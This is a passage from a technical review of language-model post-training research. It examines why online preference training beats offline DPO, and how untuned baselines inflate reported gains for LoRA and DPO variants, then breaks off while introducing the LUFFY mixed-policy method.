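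Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse answers early in alignment and high-quality answers later. If they are right, variety matters, but only for models that have had little alignment training. Their conclusion also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that data near the starting model work best, since Zephyr at first learned more from answers that were not its own. Answer quality may explain part of this, because a weak model's own answers include few good examples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also reports that relying too heavily on a model's own answers can make training unstable, and that it is still unclear when such data help.

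## Whether judging answers is easier to learn than producing them

The work on coverage doesn't explain how a model can learn more from the same human judgements when they first pass through a reward model. In a 2026 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Swamy and colleagues argue that learning to judge answers takes less data than learning to write them, and that online training works better because its first step is learning to judge.

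### Why a reward model cannot add information

The puzzle rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data cannot add information about their source. A reward model is produced by processing the human comparisons and the model it started from, and offline training has access to both. Sampling new answers and scoring them is further processing. With a reward model and unlimited computing power, a developer could calculate the best policy without sampling any answers.

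Two standard arguments for online learning apply poorly to language models. The first is that learners who practise see their own mistakes and can learn to recover from them, but a language model usually cannot delete a token it has written. The second is that rewards may be simpler than policies, so a small reward model would need little data, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

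Swamy and colleagues turn the puzzle into a theorem about two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that gives a single score to a whole answer. An implicit reward model computes the score from a language model's probabilities, as DPO does. Without the reference model, that score is $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The theorem assumes that the explicit models can express exactly the same scores as the implicit ones, and that training always finds the optimum.

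1. RLHF looks for the explicit reward model that best fits the comparisons, and offline training looks for the implicit one that does. Both search the same set of scores by the same criterion, so they find the same best score, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.
2. RLHF then looks for the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is just $\hat\pi$, the policy that offline training has already found.

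Suppose there are two answers, and judges prefer A to B 80% of the time. The reward model learns a reward difference of $\log 4$, and reinforcement learning turns this into odds of four to one, so the trained model writes A 80% of the time. Offline training on the same comparisons gives 80% directly. The two methods also agree when a reference model is used, as long as the network can represent the policies that fit the data best. If online training does better in practice, at least one of these assumptions must fail.

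### The experiment with Pythia models

Swamy and colleagues looked for the gap under conditions close to the theorem's by training Pythia models, a family of open models from EleutherAI, to summarise Reddit posts. The online and offline runs started from the same SFT model and used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters. They also initialised the reward model from that SFT model, added one layer, and trained it on the same human comparisons as offline DPO.

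For an online round, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became the preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives win rates, averaged over three seeds for the DPO runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
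|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of steps, online DPO from the SFT model beat one offline pass by about six points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, an online round after offline DPO beat a second offline pass by seven points, so longer training does not explain the gain.

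A weak baseline is also an unlikely cause, because Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, and it scored well above earlier published results. They also checked whether online training had only raised GPT-4o's ratings of the models. When they evaluated the models on the regularised likelihood objective, which needs no outside judge, an online round still improved on offline DPO.

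But "online" has an unusual meaning here. To save computation, the starting model wrote all its summaries before the round began, and they were not replaced as the model changed. Lanchantin and colleagues, who varied how often they updated the model that writes the answers, would have classed this as offline training. The experiment therefore cannot measure the value of updating the answers during a run. Its two arms differ in who wrote the answers, who labelled them and how large the quality gap is within each pair, since the online pairs are the best and worst of 25 attempts.

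### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues then argue by elimination. They collect explanations of the gap, work out what should happen if each were true, and compare that with what does happen.

One explanation, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to Tang and colleagues, is that training on a model's own answers is valuable in itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), an overview of the field, contains a similar account, in which fresh answers reveal ranking errors that are harder to see in a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues answer this only with the data-processing argument, not with an experiment. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it limits only what an ideal learner could know, while a real training run has limited computation and may not extract everything in its data.

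The coverage argument of Song and colleagues suggests that the gap arises because DPO fails to keep the model near its starting point. If so, the gap should close once both arms use the same regularisation. Both arms used the same formula, and the gap remained. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks, which also counts against this explanation. But the arms were less evenly matched than the shared formula suggests, because they applied it to different answers, and the coverage argument is about which answers the penalty acts on.

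Offline training might also face a harder optimisation problem. Xu and colleagues argued that it must escape extra local minima, but they compared DPO with PPO, which use different losses, while the online and offline training compared here use the same one. A subtler version of the explanation is that redundant data can save computation, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. If so, adding more self-generated data should help further. Swamy and colleagues added the prompts from the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the online training data, and the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is good evidence that further redundant data do little, though the original batch could still have helped in this way if it was already large enough.

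Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The best published reward models train on a wider mix of data than most DPO runs. If variety caused the gap, training on narrower data should shrink it. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with a narrower dataset, for which the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and adding an online round raised this to 65.2%, so they concluded that the gap remained.

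Their other result from this test supports that conclusion less. Online DPO started directly from the SFT model reached only 58.8%, two points above offline DPO, compared with a six-point gap originally. With 600 posts, chance can easily move a single win rate by two points. Swamy and colleagues expected this near-tie because both methods now learned from the SFT model's own summaries. But the same reasoning suggests that much of the original gap came from who wrote the summaries. The run that reached 65.2% also had an extra round of training, and there was no second offline pass to compare it with.

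The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. One version, from *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), is that the answers with the highest learned reward lie outside the dataset, where online training is better at reaching them. Swamy and colleagues trained an explicit reward model, an implicit one without a reference model and a DPO model on the same comparisons. At 1.4 billion parameters, their validation likelihoods, which measure how well a model predicts human choices it has not seen, were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 respectively. The larger models ranked in the same order, as did the win rates when each model picked the best of a large enough set of summaries.

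This explanation therefore survived, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. They object that it doesn't explain why nearly identical networks trained on the same data should generalise differently. The difference may simply come from the training settings. The explicit reward models were trained with ten times the learning rate of the implicit ones and half the batch size, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between online and offline DPO.

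### The generation-verification gap

A task has a generation-verification gap when checking a solution is easier than finding one. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but no known method quickly finds a valid route in every network that has one. Swamy and colleagues propose that many alignment tasks have this gap, with the reward model as the checker and the policy as the generator.

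This seems to conflict with the theorem, which treats rewards and policies as interchangeable. The two can carry the same information and still differ in complexity. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow it. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token, the ideal policy chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, where

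$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y} \exp(r(x,y))$$

and the sum runs over every answer $y$ that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. To judge a route, one needs to know only whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy needs to know which way to turn in every cell. Because DPO's implicit reward is built from token probabilities, DPO has to learn the complicated object directly.

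A simpler function does not necessarily take less data to learn. In classical learning theory, the amount of data needed depends on how many candidate functions the learner must search, so equivalent classes, which contain equally many functions, need the same amount. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that large neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. They list several proposed reasons for this without committing to any. If the assumption holds, RLHF first finds a relatively simple reward model and then a policy that is optimal for it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for relatively simple rewards, whereas offline training searches among all policies.

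A second theorem makes this precise. If the search for a reward model covers only some subset of rewards, RLHF returns the policy that best fits the data among those optimal for a reward in the subset, provided the language model can represent these policies. The proof works for any subset, however complicated its rewards. The theorem therefore describes what learning a reward model first would achieve if training favours simple rewards, but it is not evidence that training does favour them.

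To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. They had SFT models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters write up to 25 summaries of each post and let reward models of different sizes pick the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no visibly better. Making the policy larger did help. This fits their account, but larger reward models might also have failed to help because the human comparisons were too few or too noisy to teach them more.

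### Tests on tasks with a small gap

The explanation fits the earlier results, but this is weak evidence for it because Swamy and colleagues proposed it to account for them. A stronger test is its new prediction that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. They tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first task, the model wrote two-word summaries. Because these are so short, a policy for writing them is hardly more complicated than a reward function for judging them. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, since no human data existed. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further online round raised it only to 23.2%. In the main experiment, the same extra round had added almost ten points.

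The other task made judging harder. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written summary reappears, in order, in the model's summary. To predict this score, a reward model needs the information in the hidden human summary, and a model with that information could write the summary itself. Offline DPO scored 0.354. Adding an online round gave 0.352, while adding a second offline pass gave 0.358, so offline DPO had not yet reached its limit.

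Both predictions were correct, but each task changed more than the gap between judging and producing answers. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better, and an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller advantage for online training. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that cannot predict the hidden summary produces poor labels, and nearly any explanation in which online training depends on its reward model would predict no gain from them.

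The first version of the paper also varied the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, offline training should learn the complicated policy anyway and the online advantage should disappear. But the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues used more of the dataset. They point out that this doesn't contradict their explanation, since even the full dataset may be far too small. That is fair, but it also means almost any result at this scale would have fit their explanation.

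### How strong the argument by elimination is

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they find the "least evidence against" their explanation, a standard they support by citing the philosopher Karl Popper. They admit that rival explanations are hard to rule out conclusively. But the amount of evidence against an explanation depends on how hard anyone has looked for it. They offered only an argument against the value of online samples, and their own explanation, the generation-verification gap, has been tested directly twice, on one small model.

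Elimination also works best when only one explanation can be true, but here several causes could each contribute a few points to the gap. Even if poor regularisation does not explain the whole gap, it may still explain part of it. Better generalisation is hardly a rival explanation, since the generation-verification gap is meant to explain why generalisation improves.

### Replies and later tests

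Swamy and colleagues attributed the often lower ranking accuracy of implicit reward models, compared with explicit ones, to their having to learn something as complex as a generator. In the most direct reply, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that implicit models don't have to do this. An implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, so an answer can score highly and still be extremely unlikely. Every correct answer can outscore every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$ and the model began with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly, it can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while that chance stays below three in a billion.

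The proof shows only what is possible, so Razin and colleagues also tested what happens in training. They trained Pythia-1B to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of a network's points. On unseen networks, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. The language model behind the implicit one produced no correct cycles, even for networks in its training set.

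Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to wording instead. Updating an explicit reward model on one answer changes the rewards of other answers according to their internal representations, which largely reflect meaning. Updating an implicit one raises the probability of particular tokens, often at the expense of other tokens that would fit in the same place, so a paraphrase of a good answer can lose reward. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer a few phrases of agreement to a few phrases of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

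With ordinary chat data, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on new answers of the same kind (75% against 65%) and on paraphrased or translated answers (67% against 60%). But the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code, which were new subjects (72% against 62%). The claim that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar material is therefore too broad.

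Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may cause differences between models trained with DPO and with RLHF, and they suggest DPO's sensitivity to wording as another cause. Their cycle experiment shows how a model can fit comparisons almost perfectly and still be bad at writing answers. Tang and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in offline models, which ranked pairs better than online models did but wrote worse answers.

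*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposal formal support. It constructs a task in which an answer has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect its true reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward learner that looks for rewards with few relevant features can achieve about $k \log d / n$. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the reward learner needs roughly a hundredth as much data as DPO, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because expressing the reward through a policy can destroy this sparsity. However, the reward learner in the proof is designed to exploit sparsity, whereas Swamy and colleagues have to assume that ordinary training favours simple rewards by itself.

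Shi and colleagues also show that the advantage can reverse. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy is adequate but the reward model is not. So a small or badly specified reward model can cancel the benefit of learning to judge first.

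On some tasks, judging answers is no easier than producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation of the Qwen-2 models that found no gap between the two skills on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and other work in which models generate better than they verify. These studies measure how well existing models perform, not how much data each skill takes to learn. Still, factual questions would test Swamy and colleagues' explanation better than two-word summaries do, because the answers can stay at their normal length and people can label them. If the explanation is right, online training should have little advantage on factual questions.

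## Hyperparameter tuning and improvements that vanish when the baseline is tuned

Swamy and colleagues trained their two kinds of reward model at different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Many comparisons of training methods have this tuning confound, in which the new method is better tuned than the baseline. The measured gap then combines the effect of the method with the effect of the hyperparameters.

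A baseline can be badly tuned without any dishonesty. Researchers adjust their own method when it trains badly, but they often copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper that may have used another model or dataset. For example, SRFT, a method that combines SFT with reinforcement learning, was compared with a badly tuned SFT baseline. Giving both methods the same hyperparameters removes this confound only if both work best at the same values.

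The problem is older than large language models. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Melis and colleagues of the LSTM, a neural network that was then standard for modelling text. Two more complex networks had been published as improvements on the LSTM, and their gains had been credited to their designs. Melis and colleagues found that the gains came from more careful tuning, and that the plain LSTM did best when every design was tuned with equal care.

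### How a longer search raises the best score

Suppose a researcher tries a method at $n$ settings and reports the best score. If the scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the best one will on average exceed the mean by the following number of standard deviations.

| Settings tried | Expected best score above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
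| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary across hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the new method is tried at 20 settings and the baseline at one, and the best score for each is reported, the new method will lead by 3.7 points on average. Trying five settings for the baseline reduces this false lead to 1.4 points.

Part of such a lead can be reproducible. Scores in a search usually differ partly because some settings really are better and partly by luck. The gain from a better setting will remain when someone runs it again, but the baseline could have gained as much from the same search. The gain from luck will tend to shrink on a second run. Neighbouring settings also give similar scores, so 20 points on a grid count as fewer than 20 independent tries.

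Extra search for the side that loses, as in the offline runs of Tang and colleagues, does not cast doubt on the result.

### Variants of LoRA and the reasons given for them

The clearest recent case concerns LoRA, which trains two matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W$. In plain LoRA, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, so $BA$ is zero and training starts from the original model. Researchers have published dozens of variants, each with a reason why it should work better than plain LoRA.

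Many LoRA variants change the starting values. PiSSA takes them from the directions of $W$ with the largest singular values, so that training acts on the most important part of the matrix. MiLoRA takes them from the directions with the smallest singular values, so that training leaves the most important part alone. The two reasons conflict, yet the developers of each variant reported that it beat plain LoRA. A third variant, LoRA-GA, computes the gradient for full fine-tuning and chooses starting values that make LoRA's first step resemble it.

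Other variants change the architecture or the optimiser. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately, and LoFT adjusts the optimiser's running averages to match those of full fine-tuning. The reported gains were often large. According to Lee and colleagues, the PiSSA paper reported an improvement of around 10% on the GSM8K school mathematics test, the DoRA paper reported 37.2% on commonsense reasoning, and the LoFT paper reported a further 40.0% over DoRA.

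To check how researchers had arrived at such results, Lee and colleagues collected 64 papers that proposed a more effective form of LoRA and used plain LoRA as a baseline. Of these, 54 had appeared at major conferences or in journals. Lee and colleagues recorded whether each paper had tested plain LoRA at three or more learning rates, at three or more batch sizes (the number of examples per update), and at two or more ranks (the width of the thin matrices).

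Only 18 papers, or 28%, tuned the baseline's learning rate, and only one varied all three settings. The criteria were strict, so a paper that tried two learning rates counted as untuned, as did one that tuned only on small models of an older type. Lee and colleagues also admit that some papers describe their settings too vaguely to classify with certainty. But even on a generous reading, there would still be many comparisons in which plain LoRA ran at a single learning rate.

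### A worked example

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the learning rate. The researchers compared plain LoRA with 20 variants at eight learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. For the mathematics test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked problems and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | Variant | Variant's lead |
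|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.82% | 64.06% (LoRA-GA) | 11.24 points |
| $10^{-4}$ | 75.51% | 75.59% (LoRA+) | 0.08 points |

LoRA+, which gives LoRA's two low-rank matrices different learning rates, had the highest score of the variants. Its lead over plain LoRA amounts to one of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K.

A paper that used only the lower learning rate could have reported a gain of 11 points and credited it to LoRA-GA's starting values. The measurement would have been correct, but plain LoRA scores almost 23 points higher at $10^{-4}$, so nobody who had tried both rates would use the lower one. The claim "method M beats baseline B because of C" assumes that M beats B in a fair comparison, and at well-chosen learning rates LoRA-GA has practically no lead over plain LoRA.

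He and colleagues attribute LoRA-GA's lead at low learning rates to the size of its first gradients. Plain LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect on the output at first. The gradient for $A$ is therefore zero, and only $B$ moves. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large. With a very low learning rate or few updates, plain LoRA doesn't get far enough. A test with larger batches, which leave fewer updates for the same amount of data, fits this account. At a batch size of 256, plain LoRA's accuracy fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA's held up.

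The account is plausible but incomplete. The runs used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so larger gradients do not by themselves produce larger steps. The size of the starting matrices may matter more, because a small change to $B$ changes the product $BA$ more when $A$ is large. Rescaling plain LoRA's starting values, without aligning them with any gradient, would help separate these causes.

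On HumanEval, the programming test, only two of the 20 variants scored higher than plain LoRA, and only slightly. He and colleagues used one fixed seed for every run, which is enough to show that an 11-point lead disappeared but not to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point.

### The larger re-evaluation

Lee and colleagues compared nine variants with plain LoRA on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They tried four learning rates for every factor of ten and extended the range until it included each method's peak. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems, the peak scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another, and the best variant led the second by 0.02 points.

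In their results for Gemma-3-1B, which method scores highest depends on the learning rate. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems at a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | **20.7%** |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.00063 | **20.5%** | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

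At the lowest rate in the table, PiSSA appears to improve on LoRA by half, while at the highest it appears clearly worse. The two methods' best scores (in bold) differ by 0.2 points. A comparison at a single rate could therefore have found PiSSA either better or worse than LoRA, even with identical hyperparameters for both.

Tuning some other setting instead of the learning rate does not solve the problem. PiSSA reached only 16.1% with the best of three batch sizes when the learning rate was fixed at 0.00002, but about 20.6% at any of those batch sizes when the learning rate was tuned. The best learning rate also rises with the batch size. For plain LoRA it was 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 and 0.0011 at 128, so a rate copied from a paper that used a different batch size can be wrong by a factor of five.

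In the full comparison on Gemma, the five methods' peak scores were within 0.52 points of each other. Plain LoRA's was the lowest, but this is weak evidence against it, because scores varied so much between runs that five equally good methods would be expected to spread over roughly 0.9 points by chance. The gaps were wider elsewhere, at 1.75 points for Llama-2-7B on code and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. The widest was 2.15 points, for Gemma on code at the lowest rank tested.

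Some of these small differences may be real. On mathematics with Gemma, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, nearly matched it at 64, and led by 0.33 at 256. MiLoRA tended to show the opposite pattern. If this holds up, each initialization helps slightly at some ranks and hurts at others, which is a much narrower claim than those made for either variant.

Lee and colleagues ran all nine variants on only two combinations of model and task, and four or fewer on the others, so the evidence is also thinner than "nine variants on four models" suggests. They kept the learning-rate schedule and the placement of the added matrices fixed, which could have held back a variant that needs different settings. Still, the study undermines the usual explanations of why PiSSA and MiLoRA beat plain LoRA, because when both variants tie with it, there is no general advantage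 to explain. Each variant's starting values may affect the course of training as its developers describe without raising the score that training can reach.

### Why the best learning rates differ

The starting values do affect which learning rate works, and the theory of gradient descent suggests why. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is roughly $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

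$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\lambda\theta = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

When the learning rate $\eta$ equals $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, one step reaches the minimum. Between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. Above $2/\lambda$, each step lands further away and training diverges. If the curvature is 10, the learning rate has to stay below 0.2, and if it is 100, below 0.02. A neural network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest one sets the limit. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

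Lee and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue at the start of training for plain LoRA and five variants that change the starting values. At that point, the loss curved more sharply for all five variants than for plain LoRA.

| Variant | Sharpest curvature relative to plain LoRA | Best learning rate relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |
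| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |

OLoRA takes its starting values from another decomposition of $W$, and Init[AB] starts both matrices with random numbers. Higher curvature broadly goes with a lower learning rate, as the theory predicts, but not in the predicted proportion, since a hundredfold increase in curvature goes with only an eighteenfold drop in the rate. The formula describes plain gradient descent close to a minimum, whereas these measurements come from the start of training. The measurements also cannot explain differences among variants such as DoRA, which may start with the same curvature as plain LoRA and diverge from it later. The analysis therefore supports only the conclusion that changing the starting values can change the learning rate a method needs.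 A comparison at one shared rate is then likely to favour one method.

### Whether being easy to tune is an advantage

Defenders of the LoRA variants can reply that a method that works without a hyperparameter search is useful. Many users can do only one training run, and a variant that does well at a typical setting would help them even if plain LoRA could match it after 16 attempts.

This is a fair point, but it differs from the claim most of the papers make and needs different evidence. A method reduces the tuning needed if its good range of learning rates is wider than LoRA's, but not if the range is only lower, because LoRA's users can start from a higher default. To test this, researchers can give both methods the same small number of tries and compare their expected scores instead of their peak scores.

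Lee and colleagues ran each method on Gemma at 12 learning rates and three batch sizes, and marked the runs that scored at least 18.5%, close to the best scores. PiSSA reached that score in 11 of its 36 combinations and plain LoRA in 8. This rough comparison suggests that PiSSA's range of workable learning rates is mostly shifted, but also somewhat wider. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA also kept working at a learning rate of 0.0011, where every other method scored nearly zero on mathematics, code or both.

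LoRA-GA handles large batches better than plain LoRA, but when He and colleagues turned on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs during training, its accuracy fell from 72.02% to 51.33%. The accuracy of most other methods hardly changed. Some variants also need more memory. In the same study, DoRA used 75% more than plain LoRA, though a standard memory-saving technique can reduce this.

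A few reported gains have remained after the baseline was tuned. The LoRA-One paper, whose method also takes its starting values from the first gradient, reports an improvement of about 2% over plain LoRA on Llama-2-7B, even with plain LoRA's learning rate and batch size both tuned. Lee and colleagues cite this as a possible exception to their conclusion. The gain is no larger than some gaps they found between methods they regard as equal, so it would need to recur on other models before it could support an explanation. Variants may also differ in ways that accuracy on the trained task does not measure, such as how much earlier knowledge the model forgets.

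### DPO and its variants

DPO has a similar family of variants, including IPO, whose loss Tang and colleagues used. SimPO scores an answer by its average log probability per token, so that long answers have no built-in disadvantage. KTO borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Each variant was proposed as a remedy for a specific weakness of DPO.

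Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) warned early on, in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, that previous work might have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. They searched eight learning rates for every method, as well as each method's own settings. The table gives their AlpacaEval win rates for DPO and SimPO, as judged by another language model.

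| Model in training | Source of the preference labels | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | a public reward model | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 61.1% |

Even with tuning, which method won depended on the model and the labels. Any explanation of why SimPO beats DPO would also have to account for why it often does worse. SimPO's jump from 66.8% to 85.3% is also suspicious, because the same change of labels hardly affected DPO. SimPO may benefit more from good labels on this model, or the hyperparameter search may have missed a good setting in one of the two cases.

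Chen and colleagues also proposed a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability falls by more than a chosen amount. That amount is an extra hyperparameter with five values to try. If they ran every combination, DPO had 16 settings and the variant had 80. Under the idealised assumptions used earlier, the larger search would raise the expected best score by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Any method that adds a hyperparameter has this potential advantage over the method it extends, but here the variant showed no consistent lead. On Llama it gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on a second test, and on Mistral it was slightly behind on both. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that it reaches similar scores while lowering the probability of preferred answers less.

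In mathematics, DPO also did better than its variants after tuning. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) trained the 11-billion-parameter model Falcon2 to prefer correct solution steps to copies with altered digits. After each method was tuned extensively and separately, DPO reached 58.9% on GSM8K, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. SFT alone had reached 55.4%, so ORPO and KTO brought no improvement over it. The comparison may slightly favour DPO, because Lahlou and colleagues had used DPO to find which kind of wrong answer worked best for training. Choosing training data is also a form of tuning, although it is rarely listed as a hyperparameter. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) raised similar doubts about the whole family of methods.

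Comparisons of DPO with PPO are harder to make fair. PPO has more settings, and one run can take more than ten times as much compute as a DPO run, so a researcher with a fixed budget can try far fewer combinations of settings. Developers who barely tuned PPO have found that it matched DPO or did slightly worse. In 2024, Xu and colleagues identified the settings that mattered most for PPO and then reported that it beat DPO in all their tests. Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO that year, at most 2.5% in mathematics, and a larger effect from better preference data. The results seem to depend partly on how thoroughly PPO was tuned, so a published win for either method is weak evidence without a description of how both were tuned.

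### How much DPO depends on its settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much tuning matters when DPO is the baseline in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of the learning rate and DPO's $\beta$, then rated the models' chat answers on the Elo scale, where the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

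For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. The worst combinations left the model with a lower score than it started with. A new method could therefore appear to beat DPO easily or not at all, depending on the combination chosen for the baseline. Mahadik and colleagues trained the model only once with each combination, so chance accounts for some of the gap between the best and worst.

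Copying hyperparameters that worked for another model or dataset is a poor substitute for a search. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine combinations that they had tried at every model size. The chat-quality rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. The combination with the best overall score on the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model. The preference data mattered as much, since for the two largest models the best combination on one dataset was the worst on another.

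The best hyperparameters also depend on the task. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was 0.0000004, while the best for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning was five times as high, so a baseline tuned for one may not be tuned for the other. The loss on held-out preference pairs doesn't show which settings to choose either. Picking the combination with the lowest loss gave chat results that were, on average, more than halfway from the best available to the worst.

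These results cover only DPO, so they cannot show whether SimPO or any other variant beats it at its best settings. They do suggest a way to find out with less computing. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. Running nine combinations that far and finishing only the most promising one takes as much computing as about 3.4 full runs instead of nine, not counting evaluation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this shortcut would have picked the combination that finished best.

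## Software faults, wrong starting scores and chance variation

A carefully tuned baseline can still be weak if the software that trains it has a fault. A mistake in measuring a model before training, or a lucky run, can also make a gap appear where there is none. The explanation "method M beats baseline B because of C" then fails because M doesn't actually beat B, however sensible the reasoning about C is.

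### The case for blending imitation with reinforcement learning

Developers usually teach a model to solve hard mathematics problems with SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model, followed by RLVR. In 2025 several groups proposed mixed-policy methods, which merge these two stages so that the model learns from its own solutions and a stronger model's at the same time.

The usual explanation is that this method combines the strengths of reinforcement learning and SFT. Reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem the model never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. SFT can teach the missing solution but tends to produce rigid copying. A method that imitates mainly where the model fails should avoid both problems.

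Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, built a method called LUFFY on this idea. It extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that draws several solutions to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In LUFFY, a group contains seven of the model's own solutions and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only DeepSeek-R1's solution is correct, the average is 1/8, so that solution scores 7/8 above average and training pushes the model towards it. If all eight are correct, none scores above average, so training doesn't push the model towards any of them.

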